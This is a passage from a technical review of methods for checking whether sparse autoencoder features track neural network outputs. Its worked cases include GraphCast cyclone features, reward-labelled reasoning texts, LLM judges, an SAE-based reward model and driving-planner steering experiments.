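The knockoff method compares each feature with a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but is created without using the data's labels. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. From an SAE with 32,768 features, he kept the 512 with the highest average activation and generated a knockoff of each.

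The next step is to predict the labels from all 1,024 variables at once, using a regression with an L1 penalty. Each feature's statistic is the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with large negative values therefore indicates how many of the large positive values are due to chance. The method selects features with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

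$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -\tau\}}{\max(1,\ \#\{j: W_j \ge \tau\})} \le q$$

With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. By the formula, at most 11 features had values of −0.158 or below.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim is too strong, because when several features carry the same information, the regression may select one and leave out the others. He also describes features with strongly negative values as misleading, but with this method, chance alone should produce such values.

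The guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these particular 129 features could be false. It also requires knockoffs that closely imitate the real activations. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, whereas SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero.

To study output tracking, the analyst would replace the sentiment labels with the network's own output. Knockoffs could then help with confounders as well as chance, because they test whether a feature adds information about the output beyond what the other features provide. If another feature in the set fired on every night scene, feature C would add nothing and would probably not be selected. Feature C could still be selected if no other feature marked the time of day.

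### Random directions as a baseline

Shuffling tests whether an association is stronger than chance, but not whether finding it required training the SAE, because a random direction in a network's hidden space can also be related to the output. If a planner's hidden activity varied equally in all 384 dimensions, a random direction would typically have a correlation of about 0.05 with a linear output, and the best of 384 random directions would reach about 0.16. Real activity varies much more in some directions than in others, which can raise these correlations.

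Korznikov and colleagues, whose artificial-data and causal-editing tests came up earlier, built three partly random SAEs for language models. One had fixed random feature directions, one had a fixed random encoder, and one could adjust its directions only slightly from their random starting points. The best of them came close to fully trained SAEs on two further tests. In one, language models used short descriptions of features to predict when they would fire, with an accuracy of 0.87, against 0.90 for trained SAEs. In the other, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from a single feature. Its accuracy was 0.69 with the partly random SAEs and 0.72 with trained ones. These SAEs had more than 73,000 features, so some were likely to match any given concept by chance.

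The version with slightly adjustable directions is less random than it may seem. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but a direction within this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction. Unrelated directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The SAEs with fully random directions are therefore the cleaner comparison. They reconstructed the hidden vectors much less well than the trained SAE, explaining at most 57% of the variance in one set of tests, compared with 85%.

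Trained SAEs also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on recognising concepts and 20 of 30 on causal editing, although each comparison used only three training runs. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as proof that SAEs fail.

Antal and colleagues found a similar pattern in their medical network. They built an alternative dictionary from random directions, keeping only the strongest activations for each event, and ran the same analysis on it.

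| Measure | SAE | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from the expected distribution of ages, dates and similar properties | 0.214 | 0.435 |
| Median difference from the expected rate of other diagnoses | 0.156 | 0.205 |
| Same difference, for a feature at the 90th percentile | 0.674 | 0.460 |
| Median accuracy of simple rules for when a feature fires (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.699 | 0.220 |
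| Share of hidden-vector variance left unexplained | 0.002 | 0.672 |

The typical random direction was more selective than the typical SAE feature, even after the correction for diagnoses. Selectivity is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a meaningful unit. The SAE was far better at reconstruction, simple rules described its features much more accurately, and its most selective features had stronger links to other diagnoses. The comparison isn't exact because the SAE had more features active at a time, about 18 compared with 14.

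Stability across training runs should also be compared with a random baseline. Antal and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same network, and 53% of the features with enough activations had a match in at least one other run. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that after short training, the similarity of feature directions between runs can be within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries, even though the reconstruction error seems to have settled.

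For output profiles, the analyst can build a random dictionary with as many features as the SAE and set each feature's threshold to match the firing rate of an SAE feature. Running the same analysis on both dictionaries shows whether the SAE has more features with high adjusted lifts than the random one.

### An order for the tests

The cheap tests come first, and each later one addresses an explanation that the earlier ones leave open.

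1. **Lift, with intervals from resampled episodes.** A lift clearly above 1 shows that the feature fires more often at those outputs than it does overall. Feature C passes.
2. **Correction for the number of features tested.** Passing makes it unlikely that the association is a lucky find from a large dictionary. Feature C passes this too.
3. **Comparison with random dictionaries.** Passing shows that the association is stronger than random directions would produce.
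4. **Stratification, matching or shuffling within groups.** Passing shows that the known input factors don't account for the association. Feature C fails. For a feature that barely varies within the groups, a failure is inconclusive.
5. **New drives, cities or people.** Passing shows that the association is not peculiar to the groups used to find it.
6. **The network's errors.** Passing shows that the feature follows the network's answer rather than the true value.
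7. **Output weights or gradients.** A clear effect in the expected direction shows a route by which the feature could influence the output.
8. **Ablation and steering, compared with random directions of similar size.** Passing shows that changing the feature changes the output in the scenes tested. Editing the image as well shows which inputs activate the feature.

A feature that passes the first four tests counts as tracking the output. One that fails the fourth may still pass the eighth.

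## Studies of recorded data: cyclones, reward scores and judge ratings

Several research groups have related SAE features to numerical values by recording a network's activity without changing it. The values include storm positions, air pressure, reward scores and expert ratings. Most of these are not the network's own output, so the studies mostly don't test whether features track that output. They do show how the measures and controls described above perform on real data, including one case where the controls undermined the apparent finding.

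### A cyclone feature in GraphCast

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. The model uses a mesh of 40,962 points covering the globe, and its 16 layers successively update a hidden vector of 512 numbers at each point. Liu and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on these vectors, with 4,096 features, 32 of them active at each point, and examined how the features relate to tropical cyclones.

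The study used GraphCast's activity from 2018 and 2019, years that were not in the training data for GraphCast or the SAEs. At least one cyclone was present at 2,115 of the six-hourly timesteps. Because several cyclones can exist at once, the data contain 4,118 records, each describing one cyclone at one timestep. These records come from only 205 cyclones, with about 20 similar records for each, so the effective sample size is much closer to 205 than to 4,118.

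Data on each storm's position and size came from IBTrACS, an international archive of cyclone tracks. Pressure data came from ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model. The researchers expressed pressure as an anomaly, meaning its difference from the normal value for that place and time of year. They then measured three properties separately. The table gives the results for feature f613, which matched cyclone positions best.

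| Property | What the researchers compared | Median for f613 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The mesh points where the feature is active and the points inside a cyclone (F1) | 0.512 |
| Intensity | The feature's peak activation in the storm minus the storm's deepest pressure anomaly, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.180 |
| Pressure structure | The rank correlation between activation and low pressure across the points in and around the storm | 0.644 |

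If a feature and a cyclone cover equally large areas, an F1 of 0.512 means that about half of each area overlaps the other. This is far above chance, because cyclones cover very little of a global map. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025), there were about 10,000 mesh points outside cyclones for every point inside one, so a feature active everywhere would have an F1 of about 0.0002. That paper's best cyclone feature, from an SAE of the same design, scored 0.48 against cyclone outlines that volunteers had labelled. The best single entry of the hidden vector scored 0.01.

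How well f613 matched a storm changed over the storm's life. When Hurricane Dorian was forming in August 2019, f613 was weak and covered only part of it. On 1 September, when Dorian was most organised, the feature's F1 score reached 0.846 and its correlation with pressure reached 0.794. Both fell as the storm decayed, although the cyclone was still present.

None of these quantities is GraphCast's output. The storm's position is a true value from an outside archive. The pressure is an input value, because GraphCast receives it from ERA5 before making its forecast. The outlines that MacMillan and Ouellette used are human labels.

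### How many features share a property

Liu and colleagues measured how widely each property was spread across a dictionary's features. They gave each feature $i$ a score $x_i \ge 0$ for the property, converted the scores to shares $p_i$, and calculated an effective feature number, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. This is the formula for a profile's width, with features in place of bins. Across the 3,589 features with usable values for all three properties, the effective number was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure structure and 703.1 for intensity.

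After f613, the next three GraphCast features had median F1 scores of 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154, and most of the dictionary scored below 0.1. Many weak scores can raise the effective number, so 18.5 is not a count of good cyclone features. For example, one feature with a score of 0.5 and a hundred with scores of 0.02 give an effective number of about 22, even though only one matches cyclones at all well. In the GraphCast dictionary, f613 accounts for at most a fifth of the total position score.

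The figure for intensity needs even more caution, because the score behind it is easy to earn. It measures how much closer a feature's rescaled peak activation comes to the storm's rescaled intensity than a constant zero would:

$$x_i = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{L_i}{L_0}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the feature's median absolute error and $L_0$, about 0.252, is the error of a feature that never fires. A feature whose peak activation is about a quarter of its maximum in nearly every storm doesn't track intensity, but it scores above zero because 0.25 is closer than 0 to most storms' intensities. Hundreds of features could gain small scores this way. The best feature for position, f613, scores at most 0.29 for intensity because its median error is at least 0.180.

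The intensity values are also imperfect, because ERA5's grid is too coarse to resolve the centre of a violent storm. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, report that ERA5's lowest pressures for seven rapidly intensifying cyclones were more than 40 hPa above the best measurements. A feature that tracked the real intensity of such storms would therefore seem to disagree with the ERA5 values.

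Position and pressure structure share some features. For each feature, Liu and colleagues compared its share of the total position score with its share of the total pressure-structure score and took the smaller as the overlap. The effective number of overlapping features was 4.38, so a handful of features account for most of the overlap, but this number doesn't measure how large the overlap is. Some of the overlap may come from the measures themselves, because a feature that is active only near a storm's centre, where pressure is lowest, will tend to score well on both.

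Of the four features with the highest F1 scores for marking cyclones, f613 and f881 were more active where pressure was lower, while f1710 and f1290 were less active there. Labelling all four "tropical cyclone" would hide this difference.

### Five dictionaries and 16 layers

Liu and colleagues trained five SAEs with different seeds on layer 8 and compared the four best position features from each, to check that the result did not depend on one SAE. Feature numbers are meaningful only within a single SAE, so feature 1710 tracks Arctic sea ice in MacMillan and Ouellette's SAE but need not in another.

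| Effective number among the top four features | Range over five SAEs |
|---|---|
| Position | 3.08–3.94 |
| Intensity | 2.57–3.97 |
| Pressure structure | 1.16–2.88 |
| Overlap of position and pressure structure | 1.39–2.88 |

The highest possible value here is 4. In every dictionary, several features matched cyclone positions and fewer matched the pressure structure. Liu and colleagues conclude that this arrangement is reproducible even though the individual features are not. The comparison is coarse, however, because the measure can be high even for an uneven group. The lowest position value, 3.08, belongs to the dictionary with f613, where the leading feature scored two and a half times as high as the next. The researchers also settled on four features after inspecting that dictionary, and they calculated the whole-dictionary numbers (18.5, 59.5 and 703.1) only there.

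The seeds differed more in their best features. The highest position score in each dictionary ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, the score of f613. That feature also had the largest lead over the runner-up, about 0.31, while the lead in another dictionary was only 0.027. In one of the five dictionaries, the best position feature was not the one that followed pressure most closely. Reporting f613 alone would have made the results look clearer than they were.

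The study has 80 dictionaries, one for each of five seeds at each of the 16 layers. In every dictionary, the leading position feature had a positive median correlation with low pressure. In the main series of 16 dictionaries, this median correlation ranged from 0.379 to 0.741.

### The storm six hours later

GraphCast predicts a future state from the present one, so features in deeper layers might represent the future storm. To test this, Liu and colleagues took the leading position feature in each dictionary and compared its activations at time $t$ with the storm at time $t$ and with the same storm six hours later.

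The features matched the storm's later position better than its present one only from layer 8 onwards, and the same was true of pressure structure from layer 9 onwards. The result for intensity hardly changed. The researchers had chosen each feature for its match to the present storm, which biased the comparison towards the present. The shift in the deeper layers is therefore more convincing than if they had searched for features that match the future storm.

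Liu and colleagues still used true values for the later state in this comparison, rather than GraphCast's output. They took the position six hours ahead from the storm archive and the pressure from ERA5. GraphCast learned to predict ERA5, so its forecast should be close to these values.

An analyst could tell whether a feature follows the forecast or the storm itself only where GraphCast's forecast is wrong, and six-hour forecasts rarely have large errors. In the storms that Gu and Last examined, GraphCast stayed close to ERA5 for about two days before its storms became too weak. The analyst could record the forecast pressure at each step and look for steps where it differs from ERA5. With the activations already stored, this would need only the corresponding forecasts and no new SAE.

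### Seasons, sea ice and atmospheric rivers

Weather repeats daily and yearly, which makes it easy to find features that correlate with something. MacMillan and Ouellette found one feature that tracks the extent of Arctic sea ice and another that tracks Antarctic sea ice. Sea ice is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast, so they suggest that the network infers it from the atmosphere, but they note that they have shown only a correlation. Polar temperature and sunlight follow the same yearly cycle, and a feature for either would produce a similar curve. A stricter test would subtract the average seasonal cycle from both the feature's activation and the ice extent, then check whether the feature also departs from normal in years with unusually little ice.

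As a control, the researchers trained an SAE on a GraphCast with random weights, which had learned nothing about weather. This SAE also produced features with daily and yearly cycles, which came from the input data passing through the network. Features from the trained GraphCast looked more closely related to weather systems, while those from the random one mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, but the researchers made this comparison by eye.

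Geography creates a similar problem. A feature that fires only in the tropics will coincide with warm, moist air whatever it represents. Gu and Last addressed this problem when labelling GraphCast features by weather variables such as humidity and rising air, which are input values. For each feature, they averaged every variable over the places and times where the feature fired, and took the variable furthest from its global average as the candidate label. They then rotated the area where the feature fired around the globe in 127 steps, which preserved its size, shape and latitude but broke its alignment with the weather. They accepted a label only if it stood out against these rotations and was clearly ahead of the second-best variable. On data with no real association, the procedure still labelled 2.7% of features.

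The rotations control for latitude but not for land and sea. A feature that always fires over the same rainforest might be mislabeled as a humidity feature, because it would coincide with humid air far more than its rotated copies, many of which would lie over ocean or desert. Shuffling the dates as well would reveal the error, because the feature would fire over the forest on dry days too.

MacMillan and Ouellette used the same method as for cyclones to find features for atmospheric rivers, long narrow bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (Mathai, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) found that SAE features follow the intensity of these rivers and persist through GraphCast's layers. This would not establish that the features follow GraphCast's forecast of that intensity.

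### High-reward and low-reward texts

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers to a problem and learns from the numerical reward that each answer receives. These rewards are easy to reuse. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) used them to look for features related to good reasoning.

The researchers started from a public pool of texts with rewards between −1 and 3. After removing non-English, very short and garbled texts, they selected 1,000 with a reward of at least 2.0 as good reasoning and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 as bad reasoning. The average rewards of the two groups were 2.83 and 0.06. Leaving out the texts in between makes differences easier to find, but the data then can't show whether a feature rises steadily with reward or appears only near the top.

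The researchers then ran the texts through Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that had no part in assigning the rewards, and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on its activations. Each text's reward is therefore a label that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't output and the SAE's training loss doesn't include.

The full set of features barely separated the two groups. Its silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples lie to their own group than to the other on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.005. The score rose to 0.79 when the researchers kept the features that best distinguished the groups and mapped them with UMAP. This second score is optimistic because they selected the features and measured the separation on the same texts. Individual features differed little between the groups, with gaps in mean activation of about 0.1 in either direction.

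High-reward and low-reward texts also differed in ways that have little to do with reasoning. The median length was 1,211 words for high-reward texts and 453 for low-reward ones. High-reward texts were more often finished, with 99% giving a boxed final answer and 100% properly closing the section set aside for reasoning, compared with 69% and 83% of low-reward texts.

Either difference can produce the kind of gap the features showed. If a feature has an activation of one third on any text with a boxed answer and zero on all others, its mean activation will be 0.1 higher in the high-reward group, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Length matters if the analyst counts a feature as active when it fires anywhere in a text. A feature that fires at random on one word in a thousand would be active in about 70% of texts with 1,211 words and 36% of texts with 453.

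To test how well such cues distinguish the groups, Nagilla and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the text alone, without any SAE. A classifier's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random high-reward text above a random low-reward one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases in the full text | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits or answer formatting | 0.83 |
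| Length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

The classifier given the full text scored 0.75 on texts held back from training. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the apparent reasoning signal largely reflects how complete the solutions are. Their evidence is enough to reject the simple reading of the 0.79, but the support for "largely" is weaker. The three structural cues recover a little over half of the text classifier's advantage over guessing, and that result varied widely between test splits (standard deviation 0.20). Removing the answer formatting barely lowered the score, so the vocabulary of the two groups must differ in other ways, perhaps because the groups contain different kinds of problems.

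The classifiers also used the texts as input, not the features. A more direct test would keep only the texts with a boxed answer, about 990 good and 690 bad, and check whether each feature still distinguishes good from bad. If the reward is higher for finished texts, this restriction would also remove part of what the reward measures.

Another control suggests overfitting. An SAE that other researchers had trained on ordinary text for the same language model did not separate the groups. None of its features passed the selection threshold, and a map of the 50 features that differed most between the groups had a silhouette of 0.02. The separation therefore depended on training the SAE on these particular texts. Training an SAE in the same way on texts from the pool that were not selected by reward would show whether the selection mattered, but the researchers left that for later work.

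### What a judge holds and what it reports

Developers often use one language model as a judge to score another's writing. A judge outputs a number, so in principle its features can be analyzed by output value. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) recorded both the scores and the features, but they selected features using human experts' ratings rather than the judge's scores.

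The two judge models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. To get each rating, the researchers averaged the five possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, and rounded the result. They recorded the features in layer 53 of just over 60, at the end of the prompt, just before the judge produced its score. The median of three experts' ratings of the same summaries served as the reference.

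For each criterion, a summary counted as high-scoring if the experts gave it a 4 or 5. The researchers took $p$, the share of a feature's firings that fell on high-scoring summaries, and compared it with the base rate $\pi_0$, the share of all training summaries that were high-scoring:

$$h = 2\left(\arcsin\sqrt{p} - \arcsin\sqrt{\pi_0}\right)$$

They kept a feature if $h$ was above 0.2 or below −0.2 and the difference between $p$ and $\pi_0$ was significant at the 5% level. This is similar to selecting by lift, $p/\pi_0$, but $h$ gives more weight to the same difference when the two rates are near 0% or 100%.

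Features must be compared with the base rate because the experts scored generously. About 91% of the training summaries were high-scoring for fluency, so a feature could have 84% of its firings on fluent summaries and still count as a marker of poor fluency, while a marker of good fluency needed about 96%. This imbalance makes flaws easier to detect than merits, and in seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion, more features marked low-scoring summaries than high-scoring ones. For coherence, where the two groups were nearly equal in size, Gemma had slightly more low-score markers and Qwen had more high-score markers. For relevance, the excess of low-score markers was larger than the imbalance alone would explain.

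The selection left between 42 and 87 features per criterion. The researchers did not correct for testing many features, but only about two to six features passed when they shuffled the ratings, so chance explains few of the features selected with the real ratings. Features for different criteria overlapped less than features for the same criterion chosen on different halves of the data. For Qwen, the overlap was 40% between criteria and 83% within a criterion, which suggests that the judge does not rely on a single notion of quality.

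Haldar and colleagues then trained probes to predict the expert rating from the selected features, and tested them on 320 other summaries. The table shows agreement with the experts as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and negative values mean systematic disagreement. The "refitted" columns come from a regression that used only the judge's five score probabilities.

| Criterion | Gemma's score | Gemma, refitted | Gemma's features | Qwen's score | Qwen, refitted | Qwen's features |
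|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.38 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The features predicted the experts' ratings better than the judge's own score did in seven of eight cases, though the differences for relevance are small enough to be noise. The contrast is most striking for fluency, where the judges' scores disagreed with the experts' ratings but the judges' features predicted them fairly well.

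Most of that gap comes from how the judges used the scale. The experts' median fluency score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and Gemma matched the experts' score on only 13%. It was usually too harsh, perhaps because its instructions penalised formatting errors and the summaries were all in lower case. Yet its unrounded scores tended to rank better summaries higher. Refitting the five probabilities to the experts' scale closed about 82% of the fluency gap for Gemma and 71% for Qwen. The remaining gap is better evidence that the judges' activations hold information about fluency that is missing from their scores.

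This is limited evidence about the features themselves. A probe on the full hidden vector did about as well on fluency (0.58 and 0.59), so the information was available without an SAE. Qwen's active but unselected features reached 0.56. The same 16 systems produced the summaries for training and testing, so a probe could partly learn to recognise a system. However, a probe on 13 surface properties, such as length and punctuation, reached at most 0.14 on any criterion, so crude differences in style are an unlikely explanation.

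Automatic descriptions of Gemma's selected features mostly concern numbers, code and unrelated topics. The researchers expected some number features because the judge is about to produce a digit at that point. A few descriptions mention rating scales, and one is for the rating "3". Such features might track the score the judge is about to give and be related to the experts' ratings only because the two often agree.

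The fluency data could test this. The experts rated roughly 1,380 of the 1,600 summaries at 5, but Gemma gave those summaries a range of scores. The expert rating is constant among them, so a feature that fires more often at some of Gemma's scores than at others must be tracking something other than that rating. Input properties such as lower-case text would then have to be held constant too. Haldar and colleagues saved the scores and activations from the same runs, so the analysis would need no further experiment.

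### A reward model built from features

With a judge or GraphCast, an analyst has to find out whether the features contribute to the output. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a network in which they do so by design. A reward model scores answers to stand in for human preferences during training. In theirs, SARM, an SAE reads the hidden vector at the end of an answer, halfway through a Llama 3 model. They discard the later layers and compute the reward directly from the SAE's code:

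$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

The value here is the network's own output. The formula is that of a linear output head, but without a reconstruction error.

A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of $+8.01 \times 10^{-4}$, and one for harmful actions and advice has $-8.77 \times 10^{-4}$. Even in this transparent design, a feature's weight doesn't determine where in the reward range it is active. If an answer contains code for stealing passwords, both features might fire. At equal activations, they would together lower the reward by $0.76 \times 10^{-4}$ per unit of activation. If the training data contained many such answers, the programming feature could have a high lift at low rewards even though it always raises the reward.

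Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. The rewards of preferred answers to safety questions rose clearly, and those of other answers barely moved. The formula already guarantees that rewards change wherever the feature fires and nowhere else. The test also shows that the feature rarely fires strongly outside the target group, but recordings of its activations alone could have shown this.

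Computing the reward score from SAE features did not reduce its accuracy. The version with about four billion parameters scored 73.6 on a benchmark of human preferences, slightly above the best conventional reward model in the comparison, which scored 72.5. Replacing the trained SAE encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the result to 68.4. The random layer's units also feed into the reward by construction, so a direct connection to the output doesn't make a unit meaningful. Each description still has to be checked against the inputs that activate the unit.

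### What recordings can and cannot establish

Recorded data can cast doubt on an explanation without any intervention, as Nagilla and colleagues showed with their controls, but it can't confirm that a network relies on a feature. Liu and colleagues describe their result as "correspondence rather than use", and Haldar and colleagues also leave open whether a judge uses the selected features when it scores.

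Analysis of recorded data can also miss features that matter. Gu and Last found a GraphCast feature that fired at the same mesh points whatever the weather, so it matched no weather variable. When they removed it, the two-day forecast error for a standard measure of large-scale circulation rose by 19%. An analyst who sorted examples by forecast value would probably have discarded this feature at the start, because its unchanging activation would give a flat profile.

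## Experiments on driving and robot models

Driving planners and robot policies (networks that choose a robot's movements) turn images into numbers that control a machine's movement. Researchers can rerun them with a traffic light changed from green to red, or with one feature amplified, and check whether the plan changes. But most studies that do this label features by scenes or events rather than by output value, so even a strong result may not show whether a feature tracks the output.

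### Feature groups in a driving planner

Gagvani and colleagues linked any two features whose firings correlated at 0.35 or higher and treated each connected set of three or more features as a group, which gave four groups. The table describes the 50 scenes that activated each group most strongly, with speed and braking in standard deviations from the average scene.

| Features in the group | Route instruction | Speed | Braking |
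|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Straight | −1.04 | −0.52 |
| 36 | Left | −1.07 | +2.00 |
| 34 | Straight | +0.98 | −0.30 |
| 27 | Right | −1.04 | +1.12 |

The groups are fairly stable. With a cutoff of 0.40, the same four groups reappeared in smaller form, along with two groups of three features. A method that needs no cutoff placed 94.3% of the features in the same groups. With a cutoff of 0.20, however, weak links joined 238 features into one group.

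The researchers then assigned each scene to its most active group and predicted that group's usual route instruction, which was correct for 98.3% of scenes. Neither the SAE nor the grouping used the instruction as a label, but the planner receives it as an input and mixes it into the vector that the SAE reads. Features that only copy the instruction could therefore produce this match, so the result doesn't show that the groups track the planner's output. The split between slow and fast straight driving has the same weakness, because the planner also receives the car's past speed.

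The 98.3% accuracy is also high largely because straight driving is so common. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. For these to average 98.3%, roughly 80–90% of the scenes must be straight driving, so always guessing "straight" would be right about 80–90% of the time.

### Recombining the planner's inputs

In recorded driving, the inputs are correlated. For example, a car waiting to turn has a junction in view, a low speed and an instruction to turn. The variance decomposition of Gagvani and colleagues separates their effects by pairing each of the 9,000 images with the same six combinations of route instruction and motion history. The two motion histories were for a stationary car and a car moving steadily at 5.96 m/s.

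About a third of the variance in feature activations involved the image, either directly or through interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a feature might respond to a gap in oncoming traffic only when the instruction is to turn left. The other two thirds came from the instruction, the motion history and the interaction between them.

These shares depend on the experiment's design. The researchers balanced the sample across instructions and between moving and stationary cars, and they used two sharply different motion histories. In ordinary driving, where most instructions are "straight", the instruction would vary less and probably account for a smaller share. Some combinations of inputs are also unrealistic, such as an image from a fast road with the motion history of a parked car.

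The variance decomposition analyzes only the features, but the same 54,000 runs could also test whether features track the planned output. Each of the six combinations fixes the instruction and motion history across 9,000 runs. If a feature were still associated with planned braking within one combination, it could not be copying either of those inputs, though it could still represent something in the image, such as a red light.

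### Paired image edits

To isolate the effect of the image, the researchers edited it and kept the other inputs fixed. An object detector listed what was in each scene, a vision-language model proposed a plausible change, and an image editor made it. The 1,000 scenes yielded 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light became red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. In one scene, changing the light to red changed the model's plan from driving on to stopping completely and strongly shifted a few features.

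The shift must come from the image, though not always from the intended change. In one failed edit, the editor added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. Edits that change something irrelevant to driving would show how much the features respond to editing itself.

A successful edit changes both the red light and the decision to stop, so we still can't use it to determine which one a feature represents. Edits that leave the plan unchanged are more useful. If a feature responds to a new red light even when the planner drives on, it probably represents something in the image. A feature that responds only when the plan changes is a better candidate for output tracking. Gagvani and colleagues found visible edits that barely altered the plan, but treated them as failures of the method.

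They also compared each feature's response to the edits with the change in braking when they amplified that feature. Among the features that responded most, the two had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance if positive and negative signs were equally common. Their correlation was 0.172, which accounts for only 3% of the variation. A feature's response to a new red light is therefore a poor guide to how much braking the feature causes.

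### Steering sweeps

Of the planner's 384 features, 340 fired on at least one scene. Gagvani and colleagues steered each of these at three strengths, on up to 64 scenes where it was most active, and measured six properties of the planner's output. They ranked the features by a control score, which multiplies the size of the feature's effect on a property, how steadily that effect grows with steering strength, the share of scenes that respond in the same direction, and the share of the feature's total effect that falls on that property. For feature 137 and braking, the score is 0.715 × 0.941 × 1.000 × 0.715, or 0.48.

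The table shows the highest-ranked feature for five of the properties, with effects in standard deviations. The last two columns compare steering with natural association, which is the correlation between a feature's activation and the property across all unedited scenes. These two columns cover the 270 features that fired in at least 64 scenes.

| Property of the output | Top feature | Effect of steering | Scenes with a consistent response | Features whose association and steering effect have the same sign | Correlation of association and effect |
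|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final sideways displacement | 326 | +0.431 | 95% | 59.7% | 0.69 |
| Curvature of the path | 118 | +0.472 | 64% | 40.3% | −0.29 |
| Braking | 137 | +0.715 | 100% | 56.7% | 0.43 |
| Score gap between the best two paths | 228 | +3.028 | 83% | 58.1% | 0.23 |
| Spread of the candidate paths | 250 | +0.651 | 100% | 61.5% | 0.23 |

Individual features can clearly change the plan. The effects of the top features are probably somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the features and measured their effects on the same scenes, but chance is an unlikely explanation when the plan shifts in the same direction in every scene. Steering by a similar amount along random directions would help show how much of the effect is specific to SAE features.

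The comparison with natural association is the most direct evidence here on whether an output association predicts a causal effect. For braking, 43% of the features had an effect in the opposite direction to their association. Many of these disagreements may involve features with hardly any effect, whose sign is mostly noise. For sideways displacement, the correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.35 when computed on ranks instead of values, so a few strong features probably account for much of the agreement. Curvature is the exception, because its associations tended to have the opposite sign to the effects. The formula for curvature divides by the distance travelled, which makes it unstable when the car is barely moving.

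The group a feature belongs to can be misleading about the feature's effect. Feature 137 increased braking more reliably than any other feature, but it belongs to the group for fast straight driving. The scenes where that group was strongest had slightly less braking than average. Feature 137 may represent a high speed that the planner then reduces.

All of these measurements are open-loop, meaning that the planner proposes a path but no car follows it. The researchers only raised activations, so the results don't show what removing a feature would do.

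### A small correction to the planner's scores

Gagvani and colleagues also trained an adapter, a small network that corrects the planner's predicted error for each candidate path. The adapter uses the SAE's code, the path and the original score. It reduced the average distance between the selected path and the path the driver took by 3.44%. The reduction was 2.74% with the original hidden vector in place of the SAE's code, and 2.86% with an encoder trained from random weights on this task alone.

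The SAE version reduces the original 1.40 m error by about 5 cm, which is about 1 cm more than the hidden vector does. The researchers give one result per version, and a difference this small could come from variation between training runs. The gain is evidence that the features contain information about the planner's mistakes, but not that they track output values, because the adapter learned from the true path.

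### Separate scores for separate driving rules

Motzkus and Bernhard studied GTRS, a driving model that scores a large set of candidate paths. Separate parts of the network, called heads, predict how well each path makes progress, avoids collisions, stays on the road, obeys traffic lights and meets other criteria. An analyst can therefore compare one feature with several outputs.

Motzkus and Bernhard chose the SAE with 256 features, which matched the car's speed, acceleration and route instruction better than smaller and larger SAEs did. These three values are inputs to GTRS, so the researchers used other methods to link features to the scores.

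They first applied attribution patching to every head. This is a form of gradient attribution that measures each activation from its average instead of from zero. For the features with the largest attribution values, they then set the activation to its average and measured the size of the actual change in each head's output.

To measure head specificity, they converted a feature's effects on the $H$ heads into shares, sorted them from smallest to largest and calculated a Gini coefficient:

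$$g = 1 - \frac{2}{H-1}\sum_{k=1}^{H-1} C_k$$

where $C_k$ is the sum of the $k$ smallest shares. A feature that affects all heads equally scores 0, and one that affects a single head scores 1. With four heads and shares of 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the score is 0.53. Head specificity is different from being active in one part of an output range. A feature could affect only the collision score and do so at every level of that score.

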